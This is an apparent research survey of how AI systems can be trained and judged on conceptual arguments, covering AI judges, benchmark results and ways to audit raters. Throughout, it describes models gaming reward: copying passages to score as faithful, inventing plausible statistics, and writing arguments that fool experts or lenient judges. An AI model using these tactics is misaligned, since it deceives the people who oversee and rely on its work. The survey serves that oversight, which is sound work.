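Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, tracking what the grader rewards scores well across many kinds of task. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training. If all the rounds use one task, a skill that works only on that task gets 10,000 rounds of practice. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, each such skill gets 100 rounds, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still improve in all 10,000, provided it carries over between tasks.

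Training on ethics, law, decision theory and AI safety together, with different raters for each, is the natural way to avoid teaching a system narrow tricks. But it could also favour a system that learns to guess each panel's tastes. Theists and atheists rate arguments for God's existence very differently, so a good guess about who is on the panel could raise the system's ratings a lot. Careful reasoning is also useful on every subject, so varied training could favour it too. Which habit develops faster presumably depends on which earns more reward and on how readily the system shows each at the start.

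### Judges who were not experts on conceptual questions

Almost none of these studies asked experts to judge conceptual arguments. Wen and colleagues used freelancers and students as judges, Hackenburg and colleagues used members of the public, Kenton and colleagues used language models, and Højmark and colleagues used an automated program that scores code. Marcoci and colleagues recruited experts on reasoning, but gave them problems with known answers.

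Philosophers could do better than these judges, because they would probably have more time and are trained to distrust a confident tone. But they could also do worse, because they can't run an argument to test it, as Wen and colleagues' programmers could with code. Even with that check, the programmers accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained.

Some conceptual arguments, such as the failed critique of the Aunt Dahlia proof, have a flaw that anybody can confirm. A researcher could collect a few dozen of these, pair each with a sound version, and train a model to defend both versions to philosophers who haven't seen the flaws. If the philosophers accepted more of the flawed arguments as training went on, their results would match the freelancers'. If they accepted no more of them, that would be the best evidence so far that expertise protects judges against a model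 trained to please them.

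## AI judges that stand in for experts

When Cooper and colleagues built LMCA, rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, the dataset's 2,140 ratings would take one person about nine weeks of full-time work. A training run that needed scores for 256 arguments at each step would use that many ratings in about eight steps, and a run of 1,000 steps would take one expert more than 20 years to rate. Developers therefore collect a modest number of expert ratings, use them to build or test an AI judge, and let the judge score what the system writes.

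### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined three tests of language models into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. On this index, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score on every test.

| Test | Weight | What the model does | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates critiques, and scores well if its ratings match the experts' | About 85 |
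| ACCoRD | 20% | States probabilities and preferences that should be consistent with one another | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory | About 100 |

With these weights, the ceiling for the whole index is about 91. Only LMCA tests whether models can judge arguments. ACCoRD checks whether models contradict themselves, for example by giving a 40% chance that insects are conscious but a 50% chance that insects and fish both are. DTBench has questions about situations in which somebody can predict the model's behaviour, or in which the model deals with copies of itself. These questions have correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% right.

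On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

Models were at first poor at matching experts' ratings. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared Cooper's first ratings of 209 critiques with Oesterheld's and with those of GPT-5, the best model at the time. On the distance measure used in their rating test, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's, and GPT-5's were 0.208 from Cooper's. By another common measure of error, only a few leading models predicted the experts' overall scores better than giving every critique the average score would have.

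### What a perfect judge would have learned

An LMCA score measures how well a judge's ratings correlate with the experts' average rating. The highest achievable score is about 85, because no judge can predict the noise in the experts' ratings. A judge that scored 85 would have learned everything those ratings consistently reflect, which may include qualities other than soundness.

A judge that perfectly learned what the raters had in common would score 85 in either of the earlier model's two imaginary communities, so nobody could tell the two judges apart by their scores. But its ratings would correlate with soundness at 0.94 in the community that cared mostly about soundness, and at only 0.33 in the one that cared mostly about persuasiveness.

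Most of the scores in LMCA reflect Cooper's judgement alone, so an AI judge that reached the ceiling would largely be a good predictor of one careful person's opinions. It would also lose marks for noticing anything Cooper had missed. For example, if the Aunt Dahlia proof withstood the critique that the experts rated highly, a model that recognised why would have scored worse than one that didn't.

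Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. If a judge adds 0.2 to all its ratings, its LMCA score stays the same. The added leniency is harmless when a developer uses the ratings only to choose the best of several drafts, but harmful when the developer accepts every argument rated above 0.7.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* reports how well existing models judge arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a better judge, starting from Qwen 3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and is small by current standards.

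In the usual LMCA test, a model reasons in writing before it gives a rating, and testers average several attempts because the ratings vary. This is slow, and teaching a model how to reason about critiques would require experts to write out their own reasoning, which is much harder than giving a score.

The researchers asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning, and calculated its rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. If it gave 40% to 2, 40% to 3 and 20% to 4, its rating was 2.8. A rating calculated this way is the same every time.

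Qwen did only slightly worse without written reasoning. Its ranking penalty on LMCA's rating test was 0.108 without it and 0.100 with it, compared with about 0.17 for random scores. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, had a penalty of 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.050 with it.

The researchers then trained Qwen to match the experts. They gave it a target probability for every digit, in the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating. If the rating corresponded to a 3, the target put the most probability on 3, somewhat less on 2 and 4, and almost none on 9. Training the model only to get the average right would have let it score perfectly on a middling critique by giving a 50% chance to 0 and a 50% chance to 9. The bell curve also penalised near misses only slightly, which makes sense because the experts were not certain of their exact scores.

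To check that the result did not depend on a lucky choice of test questions, they split the data into training and test sets in five different ways. For each split, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen with three passes through the training set. All five copies judged the test critiques better than the original Qwen did. On average, the copies closed about half of the gap between the original and Opus 4.8, even though Opus reasoned at length and they did not reason, and they often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

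Three passes were too few. For one of the five divisions, the researchers trained another copy for twelve passes. Error on the test set was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve. This copy was trained on only 262 rated critiques. At ten minutes each, an expert could rate that many in just over a working week, so a developer could feasibly train a judge like this for many subjects.

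Some of the improvement may have come from learning the raters' tastes. Cooper gave most of the ratings in both the training and test sets, so a model that learned how harshly Cooper treats an ambiguous sentence would do better on the test without getting better at recognising soundness. Having philosophers from outside the group rate the test critiques would show how much of the improvement carries over to other people's judgements.

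### Worthless critiques with high scores

Most of the improvement came from how Qwen rated bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower, and before training Qwen rated many of them as excellent.

| | 58 written by models | 42 written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Share scoring at least 0.9 before training | 29% | 10% |
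| Share scoring at least 0.9 after training | 0% | 0% |

The researchers offer two explanations for why other models' writing fooled the untrained Qwen more often. Qwen may have taken fluency or confidence as a sign of quality, or the comparison may have been unfair. The LMCA team deliberately included some model-written critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed and some that those judges rated highly, so the bad model-written critiques in the dataset are more likely than usual to fool a judge. The researchers think this effect was fairly weak, and nobody had chosen critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

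It is also unclear how training removed the errors. Qwen may have learned to detect flaws in the critiques, or to give low ratings to anything that reads as if a language model wrote it. Cooper and colleagues had warned about the second possibility. Most of the model-written critiques in LMCA are weak, and most of the long ones that the team wrote are strong, so a judge could probably do well by recognising which critiques a model wrote.

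A judge that relied on this shortcut would be accurate on LMCA but useless for training. The arguments it scored in training would all be written by the system being trained and would read like the work of a language model, so the shortcut would not separate good arguments from bad ones.

### Paraphrases and translations

To check whether the trained copies of Qwen had simply memorised phrases that go with low ratings, the researchers had them judge paraphrased critiques. The copies still did better than the original model, so they had learned more than those phrases.

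But the original Qwen also gave nearly the same rating to a paraphrase as to the critique it came from. This suggests that exact wording probably hadn't fooled it, so paraphrasing was never likely to reveal the shortcut. Paraphrasing usually preserves a confident tone, a tidy structure and the habit of conceding a small point before attacking a large one. The researchers acknowledge that their judge could be relying on superficial features that survive paraphrasing.

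Translation into Mandarin changes more, and the results were less clear. In two of the five divisions, the trained copy judged the translated critiques worse than the original Qwen did. Longer training seems to have fixed this. In the division where the researchers tried twelve passes, the error on translated critiques fell from 0.098 to 0.055, almost the same as in English. The judge therefore probably doesn't depend on English phrasing, but it could still depend on an argument's structure, which translation keeps.

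A harder test would use critiques that look alike but differ in one step that decides whether they are right. LMCA already contains such a pair in its two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia proof, which open in almost the same way but find the hidden "ought" in different premises. A judge that relied on tone and structure would give them similar scores, but the experts did not.

### Judging the soundness of research proposals

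Outside philosophy, researchers have tested whether AI judges can tell if an experiment could support its intended conclusion. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference whose referees score soundness separately. They kept papers on which the referees were confident and agreed closely, and left out those with middling scores. A language model then reduced each paper to a proposal containing the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results. The final set had 641 proposals from papers with high soundness scores and 458 from papers with low ones.

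Twelve models judged whether each proposal was sound. Ho and colleagues first gave the models an ordinary prompt, then a stricter one with instructions to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Average for the twelve models | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approved proposals with high soundness scores | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Approved proposals with low soundness scores | 74.0% | 19.9% |
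| Difference, in percentage points | 17.8 | 16.3 |

The strict prompt made most models reject more proposals from both groups without helping them tell the groups apart (bottom row). GPT-5.4, the best judge under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as the gap between its approval rates for the two groups grew from about 25 percentage points to 39.

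The referees had read whole papers, including the results, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that weren't visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked twelve machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

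The published figures imply that the researchers and the referees gave the same verdict on 260 of the 327 proposals (a kappa of about 0.53). The researchers approved 58% of the proposals that the referees had scored highly and only 8% of those with low scores, a difference of 50 points, compared with an average of 18 points for the models on the same proposals. So the proposals did contain signs of the problems the referees had found, and the researchers noticed them far more often than the models did. This does not show how well experts judge proposals in general, since only one researcher judged each proposal and Ho and colleagues had removed the cases that divided the referees. TASTE's researchers, whose cases had not been filtered in this way, agreed much less.

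The models' verdicts did depend on the content. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 high-scoring proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, but it missed subtler flaws. One system that searched the scientific literature still approved about two thirds of the weak proposals at its most balanced setting. Using larger models did not solve the problem either, at least in one family, where the largest model approved more of the weak proposals than the smallest did.

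If a developer rewarded a system for producing proposals that GPT-5.4 accepts, the system would quickly learn to avoid experiments unrelated to the hypothesis. After that, fixing other flaws would do little to increase its reward.

### Everyday arguments and long lists of rules

AI judges do moderately well at predicting what ordinary readers think of an argument. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on pairs of arguments from a collection of 1,271 on twenty topics. The models judged which argument in each pair had better logic, which was more persuasive and which did more to help resolve the disagreement. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with human judges at a kappa of 0.49.

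The human judgements came from crowd workers, with only one worker judging each pair. Without knowing how often a second worker would have agreed, we can't tell whether 0.49 is close to the highest achievable figure or far below it. When Ocampo and colleagues repeated the test, the models changed their answers on fewer than 8% of pairs. This is evidence of reliability, but a model that always preferred the longer argument would be just as consistent.

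Experts could try to correct an AI judge's habits with more detailed instructions, such as LMCA's rubric, which runs to several pages. But long instructions may make judges more lenient. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether an answer broke a particular rule, then asked again with the same rule in a longer list. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting they talk to a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule about regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found nothing wrong when it saw the complete set.

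The inconsistency was nearly always toward leniency, and in every model Liao and colleagues tested, it increased with the number of rules. Asking for structured reasoning did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training of the judge did. A developer who wants an AI judge to check whether premises are true, relevant and sufficient might therefore get stricter answers by asking about each criterion separately.

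### When a system learns to please the judge

All of these studies tested judges on a fixed set of arguments that people or models had written beforehand, without being rewarded for pleasing the judge being tested. A fixed set can be useful for comparing models. For example, in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles, then used LMCA to check whether this had changed how well the models judged arguments. The training had not rewarded high LMCA scores, so it did not push the models to learn tricks for getting them.

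A judge's error rate on a fixed set is an average over the arguments in it. During training, a system tries many kinds of argument and produces more of whichever score well. If the judge overrates some kind of bad argument, the system will tend to find it and write it more often, so an error that was rare in the test can become common.

The trained Qwen judge gave none of the 100 worthless critiques in the test set a score of 0.9 or more, but a judge that scored 1% of worthless critiques that highly would get the same result more than a third of the time. If a system then wrote 100 worthless critiques, each with a 1% chance of such a score, there would be a 63% chance that at least one received it. Training would make the system more likely to write others like it.

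The LMCA team has a promising method for rating new critiques. One model writes a critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and several rated critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the ratings may become less accurate if a developer uses them to train the model that writes the critiques.

The researchers who trained Qwen see training a model against their judge as the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. They had not tried it when they published their results, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a test on conceptual arguments.

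Something similar happened on a simpler task in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026), which trained models to answer questions using supplied documents. AI judges often score such answers partly on whether they are faithful to the documents. Nagori trained the models on easily computed measures of the same qualities, such as how many words an answer shared with the documents, rather than directly on a judge's scores. Many of the models learned to copy out passages instead of answering.

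A copied passage is perfectly faithful to its source, so a judge that scores faithfulness would rate it highly. On medical research questions with known answers, the models' average accuracy fell from 51% before training to 21% after. Models that copied more tended to be less accurate. A popular faithfulness score also returned no result for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, so its averages left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

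Nagori tried to prevent gaming by penalising badly formatted answers, but the rate of word-for-word copying reached 99%, compared with 27% in a version without the penalty. Not all of the tricks did harm. Some models padded their answers by repeating the question, which didn't make them less accurate, and others stated an answer before copying, so their responses still contained it.

Nagori could measure the damage because the medical questions had an answer key. For conceptual arguments, expert ratings would have to replace the answer key, but a developer would not need many. The developer could train a model to write critiques with the Qwen judge supplying the reward, save copies of the model at five stages, and have two experts each rate 50 critiques from every stage without knowing which stage they came from. Those 500 ratings would take about 83 hours. If the judge's scores kept rising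 after the experts' ratings had levelled off, the model would have learned to exploit the judge. If both kept rising, the developer would still need critiques with known flaws to find out whether the model was exploiting the experts as well.

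## Ways to reward arguments that favour soundness

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether developers should train AI systems on expert-rated arguments at all. Supporters think AI systems will soon have to reason about questions no experiment can settle, and that expert ratings are a practical way to teach them. Sceptics think raters who can't reliably tell good arguments from bad ones will teach the systems to write arguments that only look right.

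### The case for training on rated arguments

Cooper and colleagues think AI systems may produce far more safety research than people do once they can do it as well as human experts. It therefore matters whether they reach that level before they become dangerous. Current training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so systems tend to do better at tasks with checkable results, such as programming. Nobody can check in the same way whether a safety plan has overlooked a danger, so without special effort AI systems may be late in learning to judge such plans.

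*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a broader case for speeding up useful AI applications. These include AI for philosophy, which could help people reflect on their values or tackle hard questions directly. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls unverifiable answers the biggest part of the challenge but still looks for ways AI could do philosophy well.

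In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. Most science relies on experiments and mathematics. People can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and Carlsmith considers their record of doing so fairly weak, because disagreements persist. He still expects safety to require some conceptual research, for example to identify threats that nobody can test for yet.

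He therefore suggests automating experimental safety research first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual arguments. This plan works only if researchers can get that far without major conceptual advances, and he is cautiously optimistic that they can. In a later exchange, Carlsmith accepted that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than research on making it safe. That is a reason to work on conceptual reasoning now and to slow AI development, and he favours both.

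Carlsmith also points out that experts often have good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to get the answer right. Without similar evidence about an AI system, they have to rely more on the text itself when they judge its work. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) raises the possibility that ethics is harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, and that answers in ethics are specific to human beings rather than objectively correct.

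### The ignorant client

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes the sceptical case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* It begins with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client can't see that this is impossible, so an unscrupulous expert could hand over almost anything that looked right.

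Wentworth thinks that people who train an AI system to do safety research would be in the client's position. They can't reliably reward expert thinking if they can't distinguish it from confident nonsense. They also won't notice when the training has failed, so they can't fix it by trial and error. He mainly advises people who want to rely on AI for this research to learn more about the subject themselves, since even partial understanding makes mistakes easier to spot.

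A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that checking an idea is easier than inventing one. Otherwise, the reviewer argued, somebody who had solved AI safety would find it no easier to convince people than somebody with a wrong solution. The reviewer conceded that success on training questions might not carry over to real safety research, and that a reckless developer might follow reckless advice from its own AI.

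The history of celebrated arguments suggests that criticisms are often easier to check than to invent, but that checking can still be too hard. It took a logician to find the flaw in Ayer's definition, but anyone who knows elementary logic can check it. Perry published a correct criticism of Kelvin in a leading journal, yet hardly anyone followed it.

Developers can give raters some arguments that the developers already know are flawed, and count how many the raters accept. This partly answers Wentworth's claim that the client won't notice a failure.

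### Planting flaws to measure false acceptance

Suppose researchers assemble 200 arguments and plant a flaw in 100 of them, such as a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. Experts who don't know which ones are flawed accept 80 of the sound arguments and 30 of the flawed ones. The researchers then train a system on the experts' ratings, and afterwards it presents flawed arguments more convincingly. The numbers in this example are invented.

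| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Flawed arguments accepted, of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Approval rate for all 200 | 55% | 70% |
| Share of accepted arguments that are sound | 73% | 57% |

After training, an expert's approval is much weaker evidence that an argument is sound. Experts were 2.7 times as likely to accept a sound argument as a flawed one before training, but only 1.3 times as likely afterwards. A developer who looked only at the approval rate, which rose by 15 percentage points, might call the training a success.

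To detect this, the researchers have to make the system rewrite all the arguments as persuasively as it can at each stage of training, and show the experts the new versions. The original 200 texts aren't enough, because they don't become more convincing as the system gets more persuasive. Someone who knows the planted flaws also has to check that the rewriting hasn't repaired them or damaged the sound arguments.

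The bottom row of the table also depends on what proportion of the arguments are flawed. If only a tenth were, the share of accepted arguments that were sound would fall from 96% to 92%, although the experts would be just as easy to fool. The false acceptance rate is therefore the better figure to track, because it doubles from 30% to 60% in either case. A test with a hundred flawed arguments can detect a change that large, but not a small one. Two such tests would differ by 10 points or more about one time in seven even if the true rate had not changed.

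The *BMJ*'s experiments with planted errors show that this kind of audit is practical. Its main weakness is that researchers can only plant flaws they know about. Nobody in 1863 would have thought to test geologists with an argument that wrongly treated the Earth's interior as rigid. Raters may also read more suspiciously if they know that half the arguments have flaws, so it would be better to mix a few flawed arguments into their ordinary work. The audit must also keep its sound arguments, because a rater who rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

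### Separate scores for strength, correctness and clarity

A system that receives a single overall score can make up for weak reasoning with good prose. LMCA's rubric has several scores, so one can block a trick that another allows.

Under the rubric by Cooper and colleagues, adding bad objections to a good one usually doesn't reduce a critique's strength. A system rewarded only for strength could therefore list every objection it can generate, in case one is good. The correctness score discourages this, because each false claim lowers that score. But a system rewarded only for correctness could score well by raising only true but trivial objections.

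Developers can also favour stronger critiques by multiplying the scores instead of averaging them. Suppose one critique gets 0.2 for strength and full marks for correctness and clarity, while another gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Both average 0.73, so a system rewarded for the average would gain nothing by writing the stronger critique. Multiplying gives 0.20 and 0.39, which favours the stronger critique because high marks for correctness and clarity no longer make up for a low mark for strength.

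Cooper and colleagues included clarity partly to deal with obfuscated arguments. A dense but rigorous proof can get full marks for clarity, because the score penalises vagueness, not difficulty. But the clarity score wouldn't catch the false argument about the prime number, because each of its hundred premises is clear.

The rubric also has a gap that a system could exploit. Raters should check logical claims as far as is practical, but if a factual claim is hard to verify, they may estimate how likely it is to be true. A plausible invented statistic would then lower a critique's score very little, and Wen and colleagues' reading model learned to invent such statistics. Raters could close much of this gap by giving no credit for a factual claim without a source they can open.

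Nobody has shown that separate scores keep a system honest during training. Liao and colleagues found that AI judges are stricter when they apply one rule at a time, which is encouraging. However, when Mahmoud and colleagues rewarded a language model for meeting a list of criteria, its answers became more complete but less accurate.

### Reward for surviving the best critique

Experts miss many flaws when they read alone, so a developer could have critics attack each argument and base its reward on the most damaging critique. LMCA's scores suggest a simple formula:

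reward = 1 − (centrality × strength) of the best critique

If three critiques of an argument have products of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the argument's reward is 0.4, which is 1 minus the largest product. The two weaker critiques don't affect the reward, so a critic can't give a good argument a low reward by making many small complaints.

Debate experiments suggest that hearing from an opponent often helps judges, though less reliably when the arguer has no hidden information. LMCA's raters also came to agree fairly closely about critiques, which raters would have to judge under this reward. However, they reached that agreement after long discussion, and they knew nobody was training a system on the result.

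The formula can under-reward sound arguments because it always uses the highest-rated critique. If ten bad critiques each have a 5% chance of fooling the rater, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. For example, Claude Opus 4 gave a rating of 0.9 to the failed critique of the Aunt Dahlia proof. Having a second expert check the top-rated critique before it counts would prevent many such mistakes, and would take much less time than having two experts rate all ten.

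Weak critics cause the opposite problem. If they miss a kind of flaw, the system can get full reward for arguments that contain it, and training will make such arguments more common. A system could also avoid criticism by claiming almost nothing, for example that some philosophers have doubts about free will. To prevent this, the developer could fix the conclusion in advance or give more reward for defending a bolder claim.

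### Discussion before the final rating

Averaging experts' ratings can hide a lone correct objection, as it might have hidden Hermann's. If the experts discuss the argument before rating it, the one who has seen the flaw can explain it to the others. Rewarding a system only for ratings given after discussion therefore addresses misreadings and overlooked objections.

LMCA's raters resolved most of their large disagreements this way, although TASTE's researchers improved only when they were very confident. Cooper and colleagues kept every original rating and had raters record why they changed a score, and a developer could do the same. If scores often changed without a reason related to the argument, the developer would know that social pressure was affecting the ratings.

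Discussion takes a lot of time. If between four and six people took part throughout the LMCA discussions, each critique took about 35 to 50 minutes of expert time, on top of the original ratings. A developer would probably reserve discussion for arguments on which raters disagreed, as Cooper and colleagues generally did with the rest of their dataset. But then raters would never discuss a flaw that all of them had missed. Having raters discuss a random sample of the arguments they had unanimously approved, with some planted flaws among them, would show how often that happens.

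### Writing out the premises

A reader may supply an argument's unstated premises without noticing, and so think the argument is more complete than it is. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes out the missing premises.

A language model first looks for fallacies in an argument, then lists its stated and unstated premises and translates them into logical formulas. A separate program checks whether the conclusion follows and removes any unnecessary premises. An AI judge then compares the result with the original argument. If something is inaccurate, missing or superfluous, the language model tries again.

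One of their examples is an argument that society should allow abortion because it allows contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first reconstruction relied on a general principle about anything that prevents this development. The judge rejected it because the principle would also cover celibacy, which the argument surely wasn't about. The final version includes the premise that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in preventing a potential human being's development, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. A rater can now score that premise directly, and most opponents of the argument would reject it.

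Ryu and colleagues used the system to build Arguinas, a dataset of 2,850 reconstructed arguments. On average, about 41% of an argument's premises were unstated. People checked samples of the AI's work and found that 99% of the translations into logic were correct and that the judge picked the more faithful of two reconstructions 89.5% of the time.

Small models trained on Arguinas before a particular task did better on all seven tasks tested than models trained only on the task. One model's accuracy on logic questions from graduate admission tests rose from 74% to 79%, but its accuracy at picking the more convincing of two arguments stayed at about 92% to 93%. The benefit was less consistent for models already trained to follow instructions, and one of them got worse at judging legal arguments.

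Rewarding a system because its reconstructed arguments are valid would achieve nothing, since, as Ryu and colleagues note, any argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". The logic program would confirm the argument's validity even if that premise were absurd. Reconstruction is useful because it moves the weak point into a premise that experts can see and rate, and because it removes the original's tone and style. Experts still have to judge that premise, and they may disagree as much as before if the premise is that one case is "relevantly similar" to another.

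Ryu and colleagues did not test whether reconstruction helps experts reject flawed arguments. An audit with planted flaws could test this by giving half the experts the original prose and the other half the list of premises.

### Consistency checks

A system can contradict itself even on questions whose answers nobody knows. For ACCoRD, Cooper and colleagues asked separate copies of the same model related questions, such as how likely it is that insects are conscious and how likely it is that insects and fish both are. Because the copies have no access to each other's answers, the model can't simply adjust one answer to fit the other.

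Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these consistency tests across 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

If a developer rewarded consistency, a system could no longer score well by arguing for whatever each panel of raters already believed. It couldn't tell theists that God probably exists and atheists that God probably doesn't, provided the checks compared those answers. But consistency doesn't guarantee truth. A system that was completely certain of every claim in some false ideology, and equally certain that every contrary claim was false, could pass all the checks on probabilities. Cooper and colleagues use inconsistency mainly as a warning not to trust a model's reasoning on a topic, which is safer than rewarding consistency.

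*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a related check, in which a model writes text to meet a criterion and then judges whether the text meets it. A developer could ask an AI judge to write an argument with an irrelevant premise, then show the argument to a fresh copy of the judge. If the copy finds nothing wrong, that is a reason to trust the judge less, because it either can't write such an argument or can't recognise one.

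Developers can test human raters for consistency too. Suppose a system writes a deductive argument for each of 100 claims and another for the denial of each claim. At most one argument in each pair can be sound, because a claim and its denial can't both be true. If each expert sees only one argument from each pair, and together they accept 130 of the 200 as sound, at least 30 of the accepted arguments are unsound. This test gives a minimum number of false acceptances without an answer key or planted flaws. It doesn't work for arguments meant only to provide some evidence, since there can be good evidence on both sides.

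### Questions whose answers come later

Some conceptual questions later become testable. Carlsmith gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals. For years people could only argue about whether this would happen, but more capable models have made it possible to test some of those arguments. A developer could collect arguments about such questions, wait for the results, and reward those that turned out to be helpful.

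Rewarding a system only for reaching the right conclusion would ignore its reasoning. An alternative is to reward an argument for how much it improves a reader's forecast. A standard penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a reader gives an event a 50% chance, then raises this to 70% after reading an argument.

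| | Penalty before reading | Penalty after reading | Reward for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.25 | 0.09 | +0.16 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.24 |

If the event's true chance is 70%, the argument earns 0.04 on average. If the true chance is still 50%, it loses 0.04 on average. This scheme therefore penalises persuasion that moves readers away from the truth, whereas rewarding expert approval would encourage it.

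One result is weak evidence about an argument's soundness, so the developer would need many questions. The questions also have to be new to the model. If it has been trained on texts about radioactive dating, researchers can't use it to test how it would have judged Kelvin's argument in 1863. They could train a model only on texts from before some date, but they would have less training material, and modern editions of old texts could include later knowledge.

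A larger doubt, which Wentworth's reviewer also raised, is whether skill at arguing about questions that get answered carries over to questions that don't. A system might learn to argue well about next year's experiments by studying how experiments usually turn out, which wouldn't help it argue about free will. Researchers could partly test this by training a system on questions due to be answered within a year, then testing it on questions that took five years to answer. Good results would be reassuring about questions that are slow to resolve, but only weak evidence about questions that are never resolved.

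### Evaluating, filtering and training

How much protection a developer needs depends on how it uses the ratings. When experts only evaluate a finished system, their ratings don't change the system. The developer may still choose the model that happened to please the raters most, but it is choosing from only a few. It can also use labour-intensive methods, such as discussing every argument.

Filtering arguments by their ratings makes the chosen argument more likely to be one that fools the raters. Suppose that one in a thousand of a system's arguments contains a trick that always fools them. If the system writes 16 drafts and the developer keeps the best-rated one, the chance that at least one draft contains the trick is about 1.6%. But filtering does not make the system more likely to use the trick next time.

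Now suppose the developer trains the system for 1,000 steps, with 256 arguments at each step. Even if the trick stayed as rare as it was at the start, it would appear about 256 times. In practice, training would make it more common.

An AI judge would have to supply nearly all of the reward in a run this long, so the experts' time would be better spent auditing saved copies of the system. At ten minutes an argument, one expert could judge 200 arguments in about 33 hours, or 200 at each of five stages in about 170 hours. If false acceptance rose clearly from one stage to the next, the developer could return to the earlier copy and change the reward.

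The audit works less well the more often the developer repeats it. Suppose a faulty training run has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer who tries 20 faulty runs and keeps any that pass has a 64% chance of keeping at least one. The developer is then selecting for runs that pass the audit, so people outside the project should withhold some of the planted flaws until the developer has made its final choice.
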